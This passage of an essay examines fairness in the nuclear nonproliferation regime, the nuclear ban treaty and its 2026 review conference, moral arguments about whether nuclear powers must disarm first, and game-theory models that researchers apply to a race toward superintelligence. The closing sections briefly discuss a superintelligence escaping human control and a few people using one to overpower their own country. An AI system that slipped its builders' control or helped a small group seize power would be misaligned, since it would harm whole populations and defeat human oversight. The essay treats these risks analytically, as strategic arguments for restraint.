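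India is the other standard example. After its first test in 1974, several exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for selling nuclear material and equipment. Those rules barred India from normal civilian nuclear trade. In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civilian nuclear trade if it separated its civilian plants from its military ones and opened the civilian plants to inspection. The Suppliers Group granted India an exemption in September 2008, although India kept its weapons and remained free to build more.

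Pakistan asked for the same exemption as India and did not get it. It then blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, arguing that India's exemption would widen the gap between their stocks. Tannenwald thinks the episode convinced many non-holders that Western governments object less to nuclear weapons themselves than to certain states having them.

Supporters of the 2008 exemption can reply that India and Israel, unlike Iran, had broken no treaty promise. The deal also put more Indian plants under inspection, which is why Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported it. But treaty members can still fairly object that they had given up weapons partly in exchange for civilian nuclear trade, and India now had that trade and kept its weapons. Indian leaders thought the exemption corrected an old injustice, because the treaty had denied India both the great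 powers' security and their technology.

### Limits on peaceful technology

The NPT does not forbid states without nuclear weapons from enriching uranium for peaceful purposes, but supplier governments have tried to keep the technology from spreading. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would never enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, and advocates of nonproliferation called the agreement a "gold standard". They also proposed international fuel banks, from which a country could buy reactor fuel instead of making it.

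Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Soltanieh, denounced the agency's approval of a nuclear fuel bank as "nuclear apartheid". His government had an interest in defending its own enrichment programme, but states with better records made similar points. When Argentina reopened an enrichment plant, President Cristina Kirchner said that the country was recovering a right it should never have given up. South Korea, an American ally, resented Washington's refusal to let it enrich when Japan and several European countries already did. Brazil, which enriches uranium, told an NPT meeting in 2013 that the parties should judge their work by whether it reduced the treaty's "basic asymmetry", and it opposed anything that would increase it.

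The best argument for the limits is that each new enrichment plant shortens some country's route to a weapon, and that country's non-nuclear neighbours are among the first to suffer. A fuel bank would supply nuclear power stations without that risk. This is a strong argument for limiting enrichment everywhere, or for putting it under international ownership as Baruch wanted, but a weaker one for allowing only the countries that already enrich to continue. More than a dozen countries did so when Tannenwald wrote, most of them rich or powerful. A rule that let them continue and stopped everyone else would impose a cut-off date on civilian industry, as the NPT did on weapons.

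### Exclusion from rule-making

Harald Müller, a political scientist who served on Germany's delegations to NPT conferences for twenty years, treats exclusion from decisions as a separate injustice. In an essay for the Hiroshima Report (2013), he distinguishes how much technology developing countries should receive from who decides. The exporters decide, in groups that most developing countries do not belong to. In 2004, by Müller's account, the UN Security Council turned the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules into universal law. The Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

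Singh had a similar grievance about the test-ban treaty of 1996. After India announced that it would not sign, the negotiators added a clause that made the treaty's entry into force depend on India and 43 other states. Singh called the clause coercive. States without nuclear weapons have also proposed formal bodies to monitor disarmament, much as the IAEA monitors civilian plants, but the states with nuclear weapons have rejected these proposals.

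States without nuclear weapons still have some say. NPT conferences decide by consensus, so any one of these states can block a text. An exporting country may also reasonably set conditions on what it sells, and small clubs have practical advantages. Müller credits the Nuclear Suppliers Group with keeping exporters from competing by offering laxer terms.

He nevertheless expects the clubs to become harder to sustain as more countries learn to make the equipment, and he thinks a negotiated global agreement on transfers will eventually be unavoidable. Western governments once quarreled with the United States over export controls and inspection. They settled the dispute, and the results included the Suppliers Group and a stronger inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol. The same quarrel with the Non-Aligned Movement has led mostly to deadlock, which Müller attributes to a much wider gap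 between the two sides' ideas of justice. The dissatisfied Western states also became members of the club that wrote the rules, which probably helped them reach agreement.

### Whether the complaints affect what states do

Sceptics think complaints about the unequal bargain have little practical effect. They argue that governments decide whether to build nuclear weapons by looking at their enemies, and that the NPT has survived decades of speeches about unfairness. Ford suspects that some states make these speeches cynically, to hide that they want a bomb.

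Tannenwald argues that many of the complaints come from states that are not seeking nuclear weapons. These states support the treaty but have resisted additions to it, including stricter inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and multinational control of fuel production. The United States has also struggled to interest them in Iran's violations. Müller agrees, and cites research in psychology and economics which finds that people who feel unjustly treated become angry and stop cooperating.

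Tannenwald's point rebuts Ford's suspicion, but it does not show that unfairness is the real reason for the refusals. Inspections cost money and may expose commercial secrets, so a government might resist them even under a perfectly fair treaty and still find it useful to cite unfairness. Tannenwald accepts that economic and security interests play some part. On the whole, the complaints have not driven states to acquire nuclear weapons. Müller (2010), in *Between Power and Justice*, observes that the states which began work on nuclear weapons and then stopped far outnumber the recognised nuclear-weapon states. So far the resentment seems to have reduced members' cooperation with the NPT more than it has led them to leave.

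### A ban written without the holders

After the 2005 conference, some campaigners concluded that they would never get equal rules from a body in which nuclear-armed states had a veto. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War suggested copying the campaign against anti-personnel landmines. The landmine campaign's supporters had negotiated among themselves, set a deadline and finished a treaty despite great-power opposition. In 2007 a coalition of groups formed the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN).

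Governments joined gradually. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. Participants pointed out that treaties banned biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. The campaign group Article 36 (2014) argued that a ban would stigmatise nuclear weapons and so help every other disarmament effort, and that nuclear-armed states should not regard it as hostile.

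After the 2015 NPT conference failed, supporters of a ban decided to negotiate one without the nuclear-armed states. They chose a short prohibition because a detailed agreement on dismantling arsenals would have needed those states' expertise. Negotiators met in New York in March 2017 and again in June and July. None of the nine nuclear-armed states was even discussing arms control with another at the time, according to *The Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Thakur 2018). On 7 July, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which entered into force on 22 January 2021.

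The TPNW forbids its parties to develop, test, make, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It has no cut-off date and gives no state privileged status, although a holder that joins must follow special procedures for disarming. On paper it therefore removes the inequality that India objected to in 1968. But the burdens would still be unequal, as they would have been under Gromyko's 1946 draft. The non-holders were also careful to limit their own burdens. Müller and Wunderlich report that the negotiators rejected stricter inspection than the NPT already required, which disappointed Switzerland and Sweden, and neither country joined.

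### The TPNW's first review conference

Parties to the nuclear ban treaty met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that the treaty had 75 parties and that 26 more states had signed without ratifying. Another 46 countries came as observers, so almost 150 of the UN's 193 members took some part, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

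Japan and the members of NATO did not observe either, according to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*, although the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and several Japanese opposition politicians attended. Germany had observed two earlier meetings, but its foreign ministry now said that the treaty conflicted with its NATO obligations and that Russia's war against Ukraine showed that nuclear deterrence was indispensable (quoted in Presse Augsburg's *Deutschland nimmt nicht an Atomwaffenverbotskonferenz teil*). *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026) reports that Norway, which hosted the first humanitarian conference and helped fund ICAN, observed in 2022 and 2023 but has stayed away since.

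The first review conference of the nuclear ban treaty adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and calls on all other states to join the treaty. The declaration also asks nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command and warning systems.

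The parties' most practical decision was to create a UN-managed programme for people harmed by the more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945. It will match affected communities with governments and organisations that offer help. The parties did not agree on a trust fund for longer-term assistance and left the matter to a special committee. Indonesia will chair their next meeting in November 2028.

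Melissa Parke, the head of ICAN, said the conference had already influenced the nuclear-armed states. The week before, Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had just widened compensation for victims of its own tests. Her evidence was mostly timing, and neither measure affects existing weapons.

### Can a ban disarm states that have not joined it?

The American, British and French governments boycotted the 2017 negotiations and said that a ban "will not eliminate nuclear weapons" (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). So far they have been right. The Lowy Institute found that in a UN vote on the treaty, none of the nine nuclear-armed states or the 32 allies under nuclear protection voted in favour, and only Australia abstained. The ban cannot have its intended effect unless these states change their defence policies.

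Müller and Wunderlich add that the treaty is unlikely to become customary law, which can bind states that never signed, because the governments that reject it represent more than half of the world's population. They also argue that public pressure works unevenly. ICAN's lists of cities that support the ban and companies that finance nuclear weapons work include hardly any Russian or Chinese names. A successful campaign could therefore weaken support for deterrence in democracies while leaving it intact in Russia and China.

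Supporters of the TPNW answer that critics are judging it by the wrong test. *Dual-Track Nuclear Disarmament* describes a strategy of stigmatising nuclear weapons while building institutions for their eventual elimination, over a longer timescale than that of ordinary arms-control treaties. Supporters can also point out that the nuclear states' own approach was not producing disarmament either, since talks among them had stalled years before the ban. Opponents feared that the TPNW would draw effort away from the NPT, but Müller and Wunderlich found that its leading advocates firmly supported both treaties. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that participants at the 2026 conference again described the two as complementary.

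The campaign can fairly ask for patience, but even a slow strategy should show some results along the way. The treaty had 35 parties in early 2020 and now has more than twice as many, though none of the new members had weapons or an ally's nuclear protection to give up. The allies are a better test, because stigma should affect democracies that rely on American weapons before it affects Russia or China. Germany and Norway were willing to observe in 2023 but not in 2026. The war in Ukraine may explain this, and the campaign might do better in a calmer decade, but for now the nuclear powers' closest allies are moving away from the ban.

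## Do holders have a moral duty to go first?

In their complaints, the non-holders assume that the holders owe them something. The holders might owe it because they created the danger, profit from it, can best bear the burden of ending it, or promised to end it. The holders may also lack the right to demand from others what they refuse to do themselves. But a state can be obliged to bear the largest share of a burden without having to act first, so none of these arguments alone shows that holders should go first.

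### Responsibility, benefit and capacity

In 1999 the philosopher Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality*, proposed three principles for dividing the cost of environmental protection between rich and poor states. He thought that people could accept them without first agreeing on a theory of justice. Applied to nuclear weapons, his principle about contribution to the problem gives this argument:

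1. If a party has gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent, it should carry extra burdens, at least large enough to cancel the advantage.
2. The holders gained security and influence from weapons that endanger every other country, and they did not ask those countries.
3. Therefore the holders should carry extra burdens in removing the danger.

The second premise has good support. In *Immoral Risks*, the philosopher Douglas Lackey (1985) counted 1.617 billion people in the five states that then practised nuclear deterrence, about a third of the world's population. The other two thirds also faced the danger of a nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Lackey cites the legal scholar George Fletcher, who held that imposing a risk is fair only if the other party can impose a similar one in return. Non-nuclear states cannot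 do that, and the nuclear states work hard to stop them from gaining the ability.

Shue answers three objections from rich countries, and each has a nuclear counterpart. One is that poor countries benefited too, for instance from new medicines. He replies that they mostly had to pay for what they received. A defender of nuclear weapons might similarly say that deterrence helps everyone by keeping the peace between great powers. Rendall (2007) describes the common view that nuclear weapons are a Faustian bargain, making war less likely but far more terrible if it comes. Allies that asked for American protection have accepted that bargain. Other non-holders may also have gained from it, but they never agreed to the risk, so the holders still owe them something, though less than if they had gained nothing.

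The other two objections are that early industrialists did not know they were doing harm, and that their grandchildren did not cause it. Shue replies to the first that people often have to put right damage they did not foresee, even when it would be wrong to punish them. He replies to the second that a child born in Belgium in 1975 still benefits from earlier industry in a way that a child born in Bangladesh does not. Both objections are weaker for nuclear weapons. Governments have known since 1945 what the bombs do, and today's leaders maintain and modernise the arsenals they inherited.

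Under Shue's ability-to-pay principle, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most to a common endeavour. He imagines three parties with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, who must each contribute a third. The richest is left with $6,000 and the poorest with $600, in a place where nobody can survive on less than $750. An equal rate can therefore be ruinous for one party and easy for another.

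If the states best able to bear the burden of disarmament should go first, what matters is how secure each would be without its nuclear weapons. The United States would still have strong conventional forces and an ocean on either side. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that Russia, North Korea, Pakistan and Israel felt too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence. If those fears are justified, this principle gives the United States a reason to go first but might excuse Pakistan for a long time, so it doesn't support a single rule for all holders.

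Critics say progressive contributions discourage people from acquiring more. Shue answers that this matters only if more production is desirable, which is an open question. In an arms race, discouraging the leader may be an advantage, because a state that expects to give up more if it gets further ahead has less reason to race. But such a state also has more reason to hide how far ahead it is, so the principle would work badly without inspection.

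The third principle guarantees a minimum. When some people have far more than enough, those who lack the essentials of a decent life should not have to bear the burdens of a joint project. Shue compares asking them to bear these burdens to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help mend your roof, without promising him any food. Poor non-holders could fairly ask for help with electricity, or with the cost of inspections, before they accept new limits. The principle is harder to extend from subsistence to security. A non-holder could demand protection before it gives up the option of a weapon, but a holder that would face conquest without its weapons could make the same appeal.

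Shue concludes that the wealthy states should initially bear the costs. The holders could do that by paying for inspections, reactor fuel and security guarantees while keeping their bombs until the controls worked, much as Baruch wanted. But the risk of betrayal in moving first is also a burden, and Shue's principles give the holders some reason to accept more of it, though not without limit.

### What the promise adds

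A simpler argument rests on the NPT, in which the holders promised to pursue disarmament and the other parties agreed in return not to acquire nuclear weapons. The holders received that commitment, so they owe what they promised. Although the non-holders signed freely and Article VI may require only honest negotiation, the non-holders can still insist that the holders keep their promise.

Strictly, the holders would be going second, because the non-holders accepted their limits when they joined. That makes the claim stronger, because the holders cannot excuse themselves by saying that the non-holders might not follow when nearly all of them have already accepted limits.

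The promise is much less help in deciding which holder should disarm first. The United States never promised to disarm before Russia or China, and India, Israel and Pakistan made no promise under the treaty. In a race where states have not yet made any agreement, they would have no promise to keep.

### Hypocrisy and the right to complain

In May 2003, Israel's ambassador to Britain told the BBC that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. The philosopher G. A. Cohen opened *Casting the First Stone* (2006) with this remark. He wanted to separate whether an act is wrong from whether a particular critic has standing, meaning the right to condemn it. A critic can lose standing by having done something similar or by sharing responsibility for the act, for example by leaving the other side with few alternatives.

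Non-holders can use the same reasoning against the holders. A state has no standing to condemn others for doing what it does itself, unless there is a relevant difference between them. The holders keep their own nuclear weapons but condemn other states for seeking them, so without such a difference they have no standing to condemn those states.

A holder that complains about the latest programme may have helped to cause it, which can make the charge more serious. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) describes a chain of fear in which the United States and the Soviet Union frightened China into building its arsenal, China's arsenal helped to motivate India's programme, and India's capability spurred Pakistan's.

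A complaint can be correct, however, even when the state making it has lost the right to complain. Suppose a state with thousands of warheads tells another that one more nuclear arsenal would make an accidental war more likely. The second state can reasonably refuse to be lectured, but the first state's hypocrisy has no bearing on whether the warning is correct. Ireland or Mexico, which have no nuclear weapons, could make the same complaint without hypocrisy, and the second state would have to answer it.

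Hypocrisy does not by itself create a duty to disarm. A holder could end its hypocrisy by giving up its weapons or by no longer objecting when others acquire them. The second option would be consistent but probably more dangerous. To show that the holder must disarm, non-holders need another principle, such as responsibility for the risk or the duty to keep a promise.

Arguments about standing can also easily be turned against the people who make them. A later paper with the same main title, *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen had no standing to criticize Israel because his criticism was ungrounded and motivated by anger. Even if that is right, it does not show that his account of standing is mistaken, nor does it settle whether attacks on civilians can be justified.

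### A government's duty to its own citizens

The most familiar argument against going first is that a government has a special duty to protect its people, so it must not give up nuclear weapons before its rivals do if that would expose its people to attack or conquest. The duty may also extend to allies. Diplomatic Courier's *Is Nuclear War Inevitable* raises the question of whether the United States could still deter further Russian aggression in Europe if it signed the ban treaty and destroyed its arsenal.

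A government's duty to protect its citizens is a serious reason against complete disarmament while a hostile state keeps its weapons. But every government has this duty. McMahan observes that most arguments for nuclear deterrence do not depend on anything unique to one country's situation, so they permit other states to arm as well. A holder that relies only on this duty therefore has a much weaker case for telling non-holders to abstain.

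Governments also face limits on what they may do to foreigners for their own people's sake. Parents may put their own child first, but they may not drive through a crowd to get the child to school on time. Nuclear weapons endanger a holder's own citizens too, by making their cities targets. And the duty to protect citizens justifies only the weapons that protection requires. If a few hundred warheads would deter an attack, it does not justify keeping several thousand.

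According to the Carnegie Endowment, leaders of nuclear-armed states believe that unilateral disarmament would destroy them politically. This helps explain why they keep their weapons, but only the safety of its citizens, not its own survival, gives a government a moral reason to do so.

### Safer hands and Nye's conditions

A state that already holds nuclear weapons can argue that it is less likely than a newcomer to use one or lose control of it. If so, the world may be safer if the holder keeps its weapons while others abstain. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) defends a version of this argument. It suggests that people might have wanted either every state or no state to get the bomb, but might have approved Roosevelt's decision to develop it first if they had known Hitler's Germany would get it. The column also warns that if all countries agreed to disarm, the successful cheats would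 probably be authoritarian states with little transparency.

The German example is a better reason to build the weapon than to keep it, because Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test. The NPT's cut-off date is also a poor guide to which states can be trusted with nuclear weapons, since it let in the Soviet Union and Mao's China as recognised holders. A government is a poor judge of its own trustworthiness, and it cannot vouch for its successors. Still, the risk of cheating is a good reason to want inspection in place before the last weapons are given up.

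The American political scientist Joseph Nye tried to state when a country may possess nuclear weapons at all. His book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) gives five conditions for what he called just deterrence:

- self-defence is the only cause, and it is a limited one
- governments never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons
- they minimise harm to innocent people
- they reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term
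- they reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

The Taipei Times column applies similar conditions to unequal possession. It argues that other countries could accept this inequality as moral if, among other things, the holders limited the weapons' purpose to self-defence and took special steps to make their use less likely. A holder that expands its arsenal, or gives the weapons a larger role in its plans, can no longer use Nye's conditions to defend its privileged position. The five recognised holders did poorly on this test at the 2026 review conference, where they resisted commitments to rely less on their weapons.

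Nye (2023) returned to the subject in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* and found that the central difficulty had not changed: a weapon deters only if it might be used, but a weapon that is easy to use could have highly immoral consequences. He thought some risk was unavoidable and the moral task was to find the best way to lower it, though abolition might be a worthy long-term goal. Rohlfing (2023), in *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence*, replied that Nye's conditions were admirable but that states could not meet them, because the risks are inherent in deterrence. If she is right, the holders have no lasting moral permission to keep the weapons, although they might still need to disarm together.

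### Lackey, Kavka and Hardin on disarming alone

Critics of going first also say it might increase the total danger. In the early 1980s, philosophers debated whether the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

Lackey began the debate in the summer of 1982 with "Missiles and Morals", and summarised its central calculation in *Immoral Risks*. Under deterrence, the most likely nuclear war is one in which both sides fire. If the United States had disarmed, the most likely war would be a one-sided Soviet attack, because there would be no American weapons to destroy or to fire back. Lackey estimated that a two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack.

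To compare the policies, he multiplied the number of deaths in each war by its probability. Let N be the deaths in the one-sided attack, so that the two-sided war kills 15N, taking Lackey's lowest figure. Let p be the probability of the two-sided war under deterrence, and q the probability of the one-sided attack after disarmament. Deterrence then causes fewer expected deaths only if

15pN < qN, or equivalently q > 15p.

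By Lackey's count, deterrence can be expected to save more lives than disarming only if disarming would make a nuclear attack on the United States more than fifteen times as likely as nuclear war already was. If the chance of war under deterrence is 2 per cent, the chance of an attack after disarming would have to be above 30 per cent. If the chance of war under deterrence is above one in fifteen, or about 6.7 per cent, deterrence cannot be expected to save more lives, because the chance of an attack cannot exceed 100 per cent. Lackey did not believe that disarming would raise the risk that much, so he concluded that deterrence was the worse policy when judged by lives lost.

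Gregory Kavka and Russell Hardin criticized Lackey's argument in the summer 1983 issue of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, and Lackey answered them in the same issue in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983). Kavka relied on an argument he had made in 1980. He thought nobody could estimate these probabilities precisely enough to multiply them, but people could still judge which disaster was more likely. He argued that when the possible outcomes are all disasters of roughly comparable size, it is rational to make disaster as unlikely as possible. He judged that a disarmed United States was more likely to suffer Soviet attack or domination than an armed one was to suffer nuclear war, so he preferred deterrence.

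Kavka therefore disagreed with Lackey about two things. He counted Soviet domination among the disasters, while Lackey's ratio counted only deaths in a nuclear war. Kavka's rule also gave no extra weight to the fifteen-to-one difference in casualties. That is hard to accept if the difference is close to what Lackey thought, because a policy that makes disaster slightly less likely but fifteen times as deadly is not obviously the cautious one.

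Hardin compared unilateral disarmament with mutual disarmament, an option that Lackey's ratio leaves out. Mutual disarmament would avoid both a two-sided war and a one-sided attack, if each side could check that the other had disarmed. A state that disarms alone may also give up weapons it could have traded for the other side's disarmament. But these points count against going first only if a mutual deal is available. A government that praises mutual disarmament but never negotiates it still has to defend deterrence against Lackey's comparison.

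Lackey knew that many people worried about nuclear blackmail as well as attack. According to *The Ethics of the Bomb*, a Dartmouth Alumni Magazine account of a college course on the subject, the usual reply to arguments like his is that deterrence carries a small chance of nuclear war, the worse disaster, while disarmament carries a larger chance of Soviet domination, the milder one. McMahan accepted this framing and still favoured disarmament. He thought nuclear war far worse than Soviet domination, above all because it could prevent future generations from existing, and he argued that disarming would not raise the chance of domination by much more than it lowered the chance of war. He conceded that the argument would be less likely to succeed if deterrence carried only a very low probability of war, because disarming would then remove little risk.

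We cannot tell from the historical record how low that probability is. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of nuclear war had been a steady 1 per cent a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 44 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been about 92 per cent. The absence of nuclear war fits the lower figure better but is quite compatible with either. Over thirty years, the period McMahan had in mind, a 1 per cent annual risk adds up to 26 per cent, well above the level at which deterrence can do better than disarmament on Lackey's measure. A 0.1 per cent annual risk adds up to 3 per cent, and deterrence would then do better only if a disarmed country faced more than about a 44 per cent chance of nuclear attack.

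A 44 per cent chance seems high, so Lackey's conclusion holds for a wide range of estimates if only deaths from a nuclear attack count. His critics have a better case when they include other effects. Nye notes that, other things being equal, a lower risk of nuclear conflict comes with a higher risk of conventional conflict, because the weapons then do less to deter it. An unprotected ally might also build its own bomb, which could lead to a two-sided nuclear war without the United States. McMahan expected the opposite effect on the spread of weapons, because deterrence shows other states how valuable they are. Neither side could measure these effects, which probably matter more than the figures in the ratio.

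Lackey's comparison and McMahan's argument show only that complete unilateral disarmament would be better than deterrence as the superpowers practised it, not that it is the best policy available. McMahan says that a minimal deterrent, the smallest arsenal that would reliably prevent a nuclear attack, might be better than either disarmament or existing deterrence. The philosopher James Sterba took a middle position in which a superpower would keep a nuclear force able to survive an attack. A holder could act on either idea without waiting for its rivals or giving up all its nuclear weapons.

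### What a state owes when others do nothing

Rivals may refuse to do their part even when everyone agrees on what would be fair. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the legal philosopher Liam Murphy asked how much individuals must sacrifice to help others. He argued that when some people do less than their share, the rest do not have to make up the difference. They must still do as much good as they can, but they need not end up worse off than they would be if everyone did their share.

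Murphy's limit applies to the size of the sacrifice. Suppose two rivals should each destroy 1,000 warheads. Neither loses much security if both do it, but a state that does it alone may lose far more. Under Murphy's rule, that state can stop once it has lost as much as it would have if both had complied. It would still have a duty to take steps that require little sacrifice even if its rival does not follow, such as scrapping weapons it does not need for deterrence or improving its safeguards against accidental launch.

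In the usual objection to Murphy, two children are drowning and two adults could each easily save one. If one adult walks away, Murphy's rule seems to allow the other to save one child and let the second drown. Most people think that is wrong when the second rescue is also easy. By the same reasoning, a holder that could prevent a catastrophe with little extra sacrifice should do more than its original share, even if that is unfair.

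More basically, Murphy's rule may not protect the holders because it limits duties to help, and ordinarily nobody may harm other people just because others are doing so too. If keeping a nuclear arsenal wrongly imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, reducing that risk is not a favour to them. Lackey makes a similar point about the suggestion that the United States had made the world safer by deciding not to attack its rivals before they could arm, which he compares to a driver claiming credit for not driving drunk.

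A driver who puts others at risk can always stop the car, but a holder that disarms in front of an armed enemy may only replace one danger with another. So the duty not to impose risk is strongest where unilateral steps would clearly lower the total risk: cutting surplus weapons, keeping the rest under tighter control, and refusing to threaten states that have none. A rival's failure to reciprocate is a poor excuse for not taking those steps. Nobody can say with much confidence whether giving up the last few hundred warheads unilaterally would save lives or lead to more deaths. For those warheads, the moral arguments establish a duty to seek a joint agreement seriously, but not a duty to go first.

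## When is it in the leader's interest to move first?

A leader with no moral duty to restrain first may still have a selfish reason to do so, depending largely on how the follower would respond. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of that response. Researchers have recently applied both to superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field.

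### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In each table, two states choose between restraint and racing. State A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
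| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables differ only in what a state gets by racing while the other holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma that payoff is 4, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Both race and get 1, although mutual restraint would give each of them 3. In the trust dilemma the payoff is 2, so a state that is sure the other will hold back prefers to hold back too. A state races in this game only because it fears holding back alone, which would leave it with 0.

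Suppose A restrains first, and B sees this before deciding. In the prisoner's dilemma, B races because it gets 4 instead of 3, and A ends up with 0 instead of 1. In the trust dilemma, B restrains because it gets 3 instead of 2, so A's move starts cooperation. A doesn't need a promise from B, but it does need to judge B's preferences correctly, because even a leader who sincerely wants mutual restraint can lose by going first if the follower would rather win alone.

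Restraint can also last in a prisoner's dilemma that the same states play many times, because each can punish cheating in the next round. This helps with warheads, which states build over decades, but much less in a race that one side might win for good.

### Is the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that restraining first is in the leader's interest. They draw this conclusion from the two assumptions behind the usual case for racing, and take no position on how likely the technology is to escape human control. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, arriving too suddenly for rivals to keep pace and strong enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that states understand this, act rationally and care most about their survival.

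Three dangers follow from these assumptions. A rival that saw such a project nearing completion would have reason to attack its data centres first, because afterwards it would be at the winner's mercy. A builder that lost control of a system that could defeat great powers would be in as much danger as everyone else, and a sudden leap in capability would leave it little time to develop safeguards. The few people who controlled a working system could also overpower the rest of their own country, so the United States might cease to be a democracy even if it won the race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected others to.

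Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both cooperate, 2 for a state that defects alone, 1 each if both defect, and 0 for a state that cooperates alone. If q is the chance that the other side cooperates, a state should cooperate when 10q > 2q + (1 − q), that is, when q is above one in nine. They infer that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. That follows from their reasoning, but the threshold is low because they chose 10 as the payoff for mutual cooperation. With the 3 used in the trust-dilemma table above, q would have to be above one in two.

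A state might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers a Chinese lead as bad as losing control, it will build. A credible agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent would make restraint the better choice.

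A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out where one game turns into the other. Let V be the value of winning, K the harm of a catastrophe and d its probability, with mutual restraint worth 0. A state whose rival has paused gains by building only if

(1 − d)V > dK, or equivalently d < V/(V + K).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 10 per cent and a trust dilemma when it is above. If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent.

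The post points out that the harm of losing to a rival does not appear in this formula, but that harm does affect how much trust a state needs. With a 20 per cent risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, and even odds in the race, a state should restrain when it is more than 44 per cent sure the other will too, if losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71 per cent. Fear of losing to the rival can therefore keep both states racing in a trust dilemma even though both would prefer to stop.

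Other researchers still model the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a weighted figure for its rival's. Under that definition, a state that pauses alone always loses security, but the formula has no term for a catastrophe that harms both. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) assumes that one of two countries will build human-level AI, so they can choose only how fast to go. It finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides outweigh the advantage of being first, though countries may still accelerate. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

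The disagreement is mostly about payoffs, and Katzke and Futerman's assumptions about them are open to challenge. If AI strengthens armed forces gradually and several states keep pace, a race is less dangerous for everyone. They answer that states would then have no reason to race for superintelligence in particular. But states would still have ordinary military and commercial reasons to develop AI quickly, and Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Their argument therefore supports only a narrow agreement on superintelligence projects.

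The model also assumes fears that the decision-makers may not share. Officials who expect to control a superintelligence may welcome the power it gives them at home. They may also see defeat as the more urgent danger, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of lagging behind could lead them to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. The LessWrong post bases its estimate of the payoffs largely on public statements by the heads of AI companies, but government officials would decide whether to sign a treaty.

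### The same treaty for a leader and a follower

Both tables treat the two states as equals, but a leader gives up a better chance of winning than a follower does. The following calculation is a deliberate simplification with invented numbers. An agreement is worth 1 to each state, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Winning is worth W, a state's chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs is p, and the chance of catastrophe is d. A state joins if racing is worth no more than the agreement:

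(1 − d)pW ≤ 1.

Let W be 1.5. The table shows what racing is worth to each side.

| Chance of catastrophe | Leader, p = 0.8 | Follower, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | 0.96, so it joins | 0.24, so it joins |
| d = 0.1 | 1.08, so it refuses | 0.27, so it joins |

The leader switches from racing to restraint when the risk reaches one in six. The follower will join at any level of risk, because it would probably lose the race.

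Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use essentially the same inequality. They start with states already inside an AI agreement and ask when one would cheat. With W at 1.5 and d at 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only for a state with more than a 74 per cent chance of winning the resulting race. They then treat joining the agreement as another round of the same game, with one side starting ahead. They judge that, given plausible values, even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join, and that a follower could offer concessions if the leader would not. Their inequality also implies that if the risk, d, is above 1 − 1/W, which is one in three here, no lead is large enough to make racing worthwhile. They print that threshold as 1/W, apparently by mistake.

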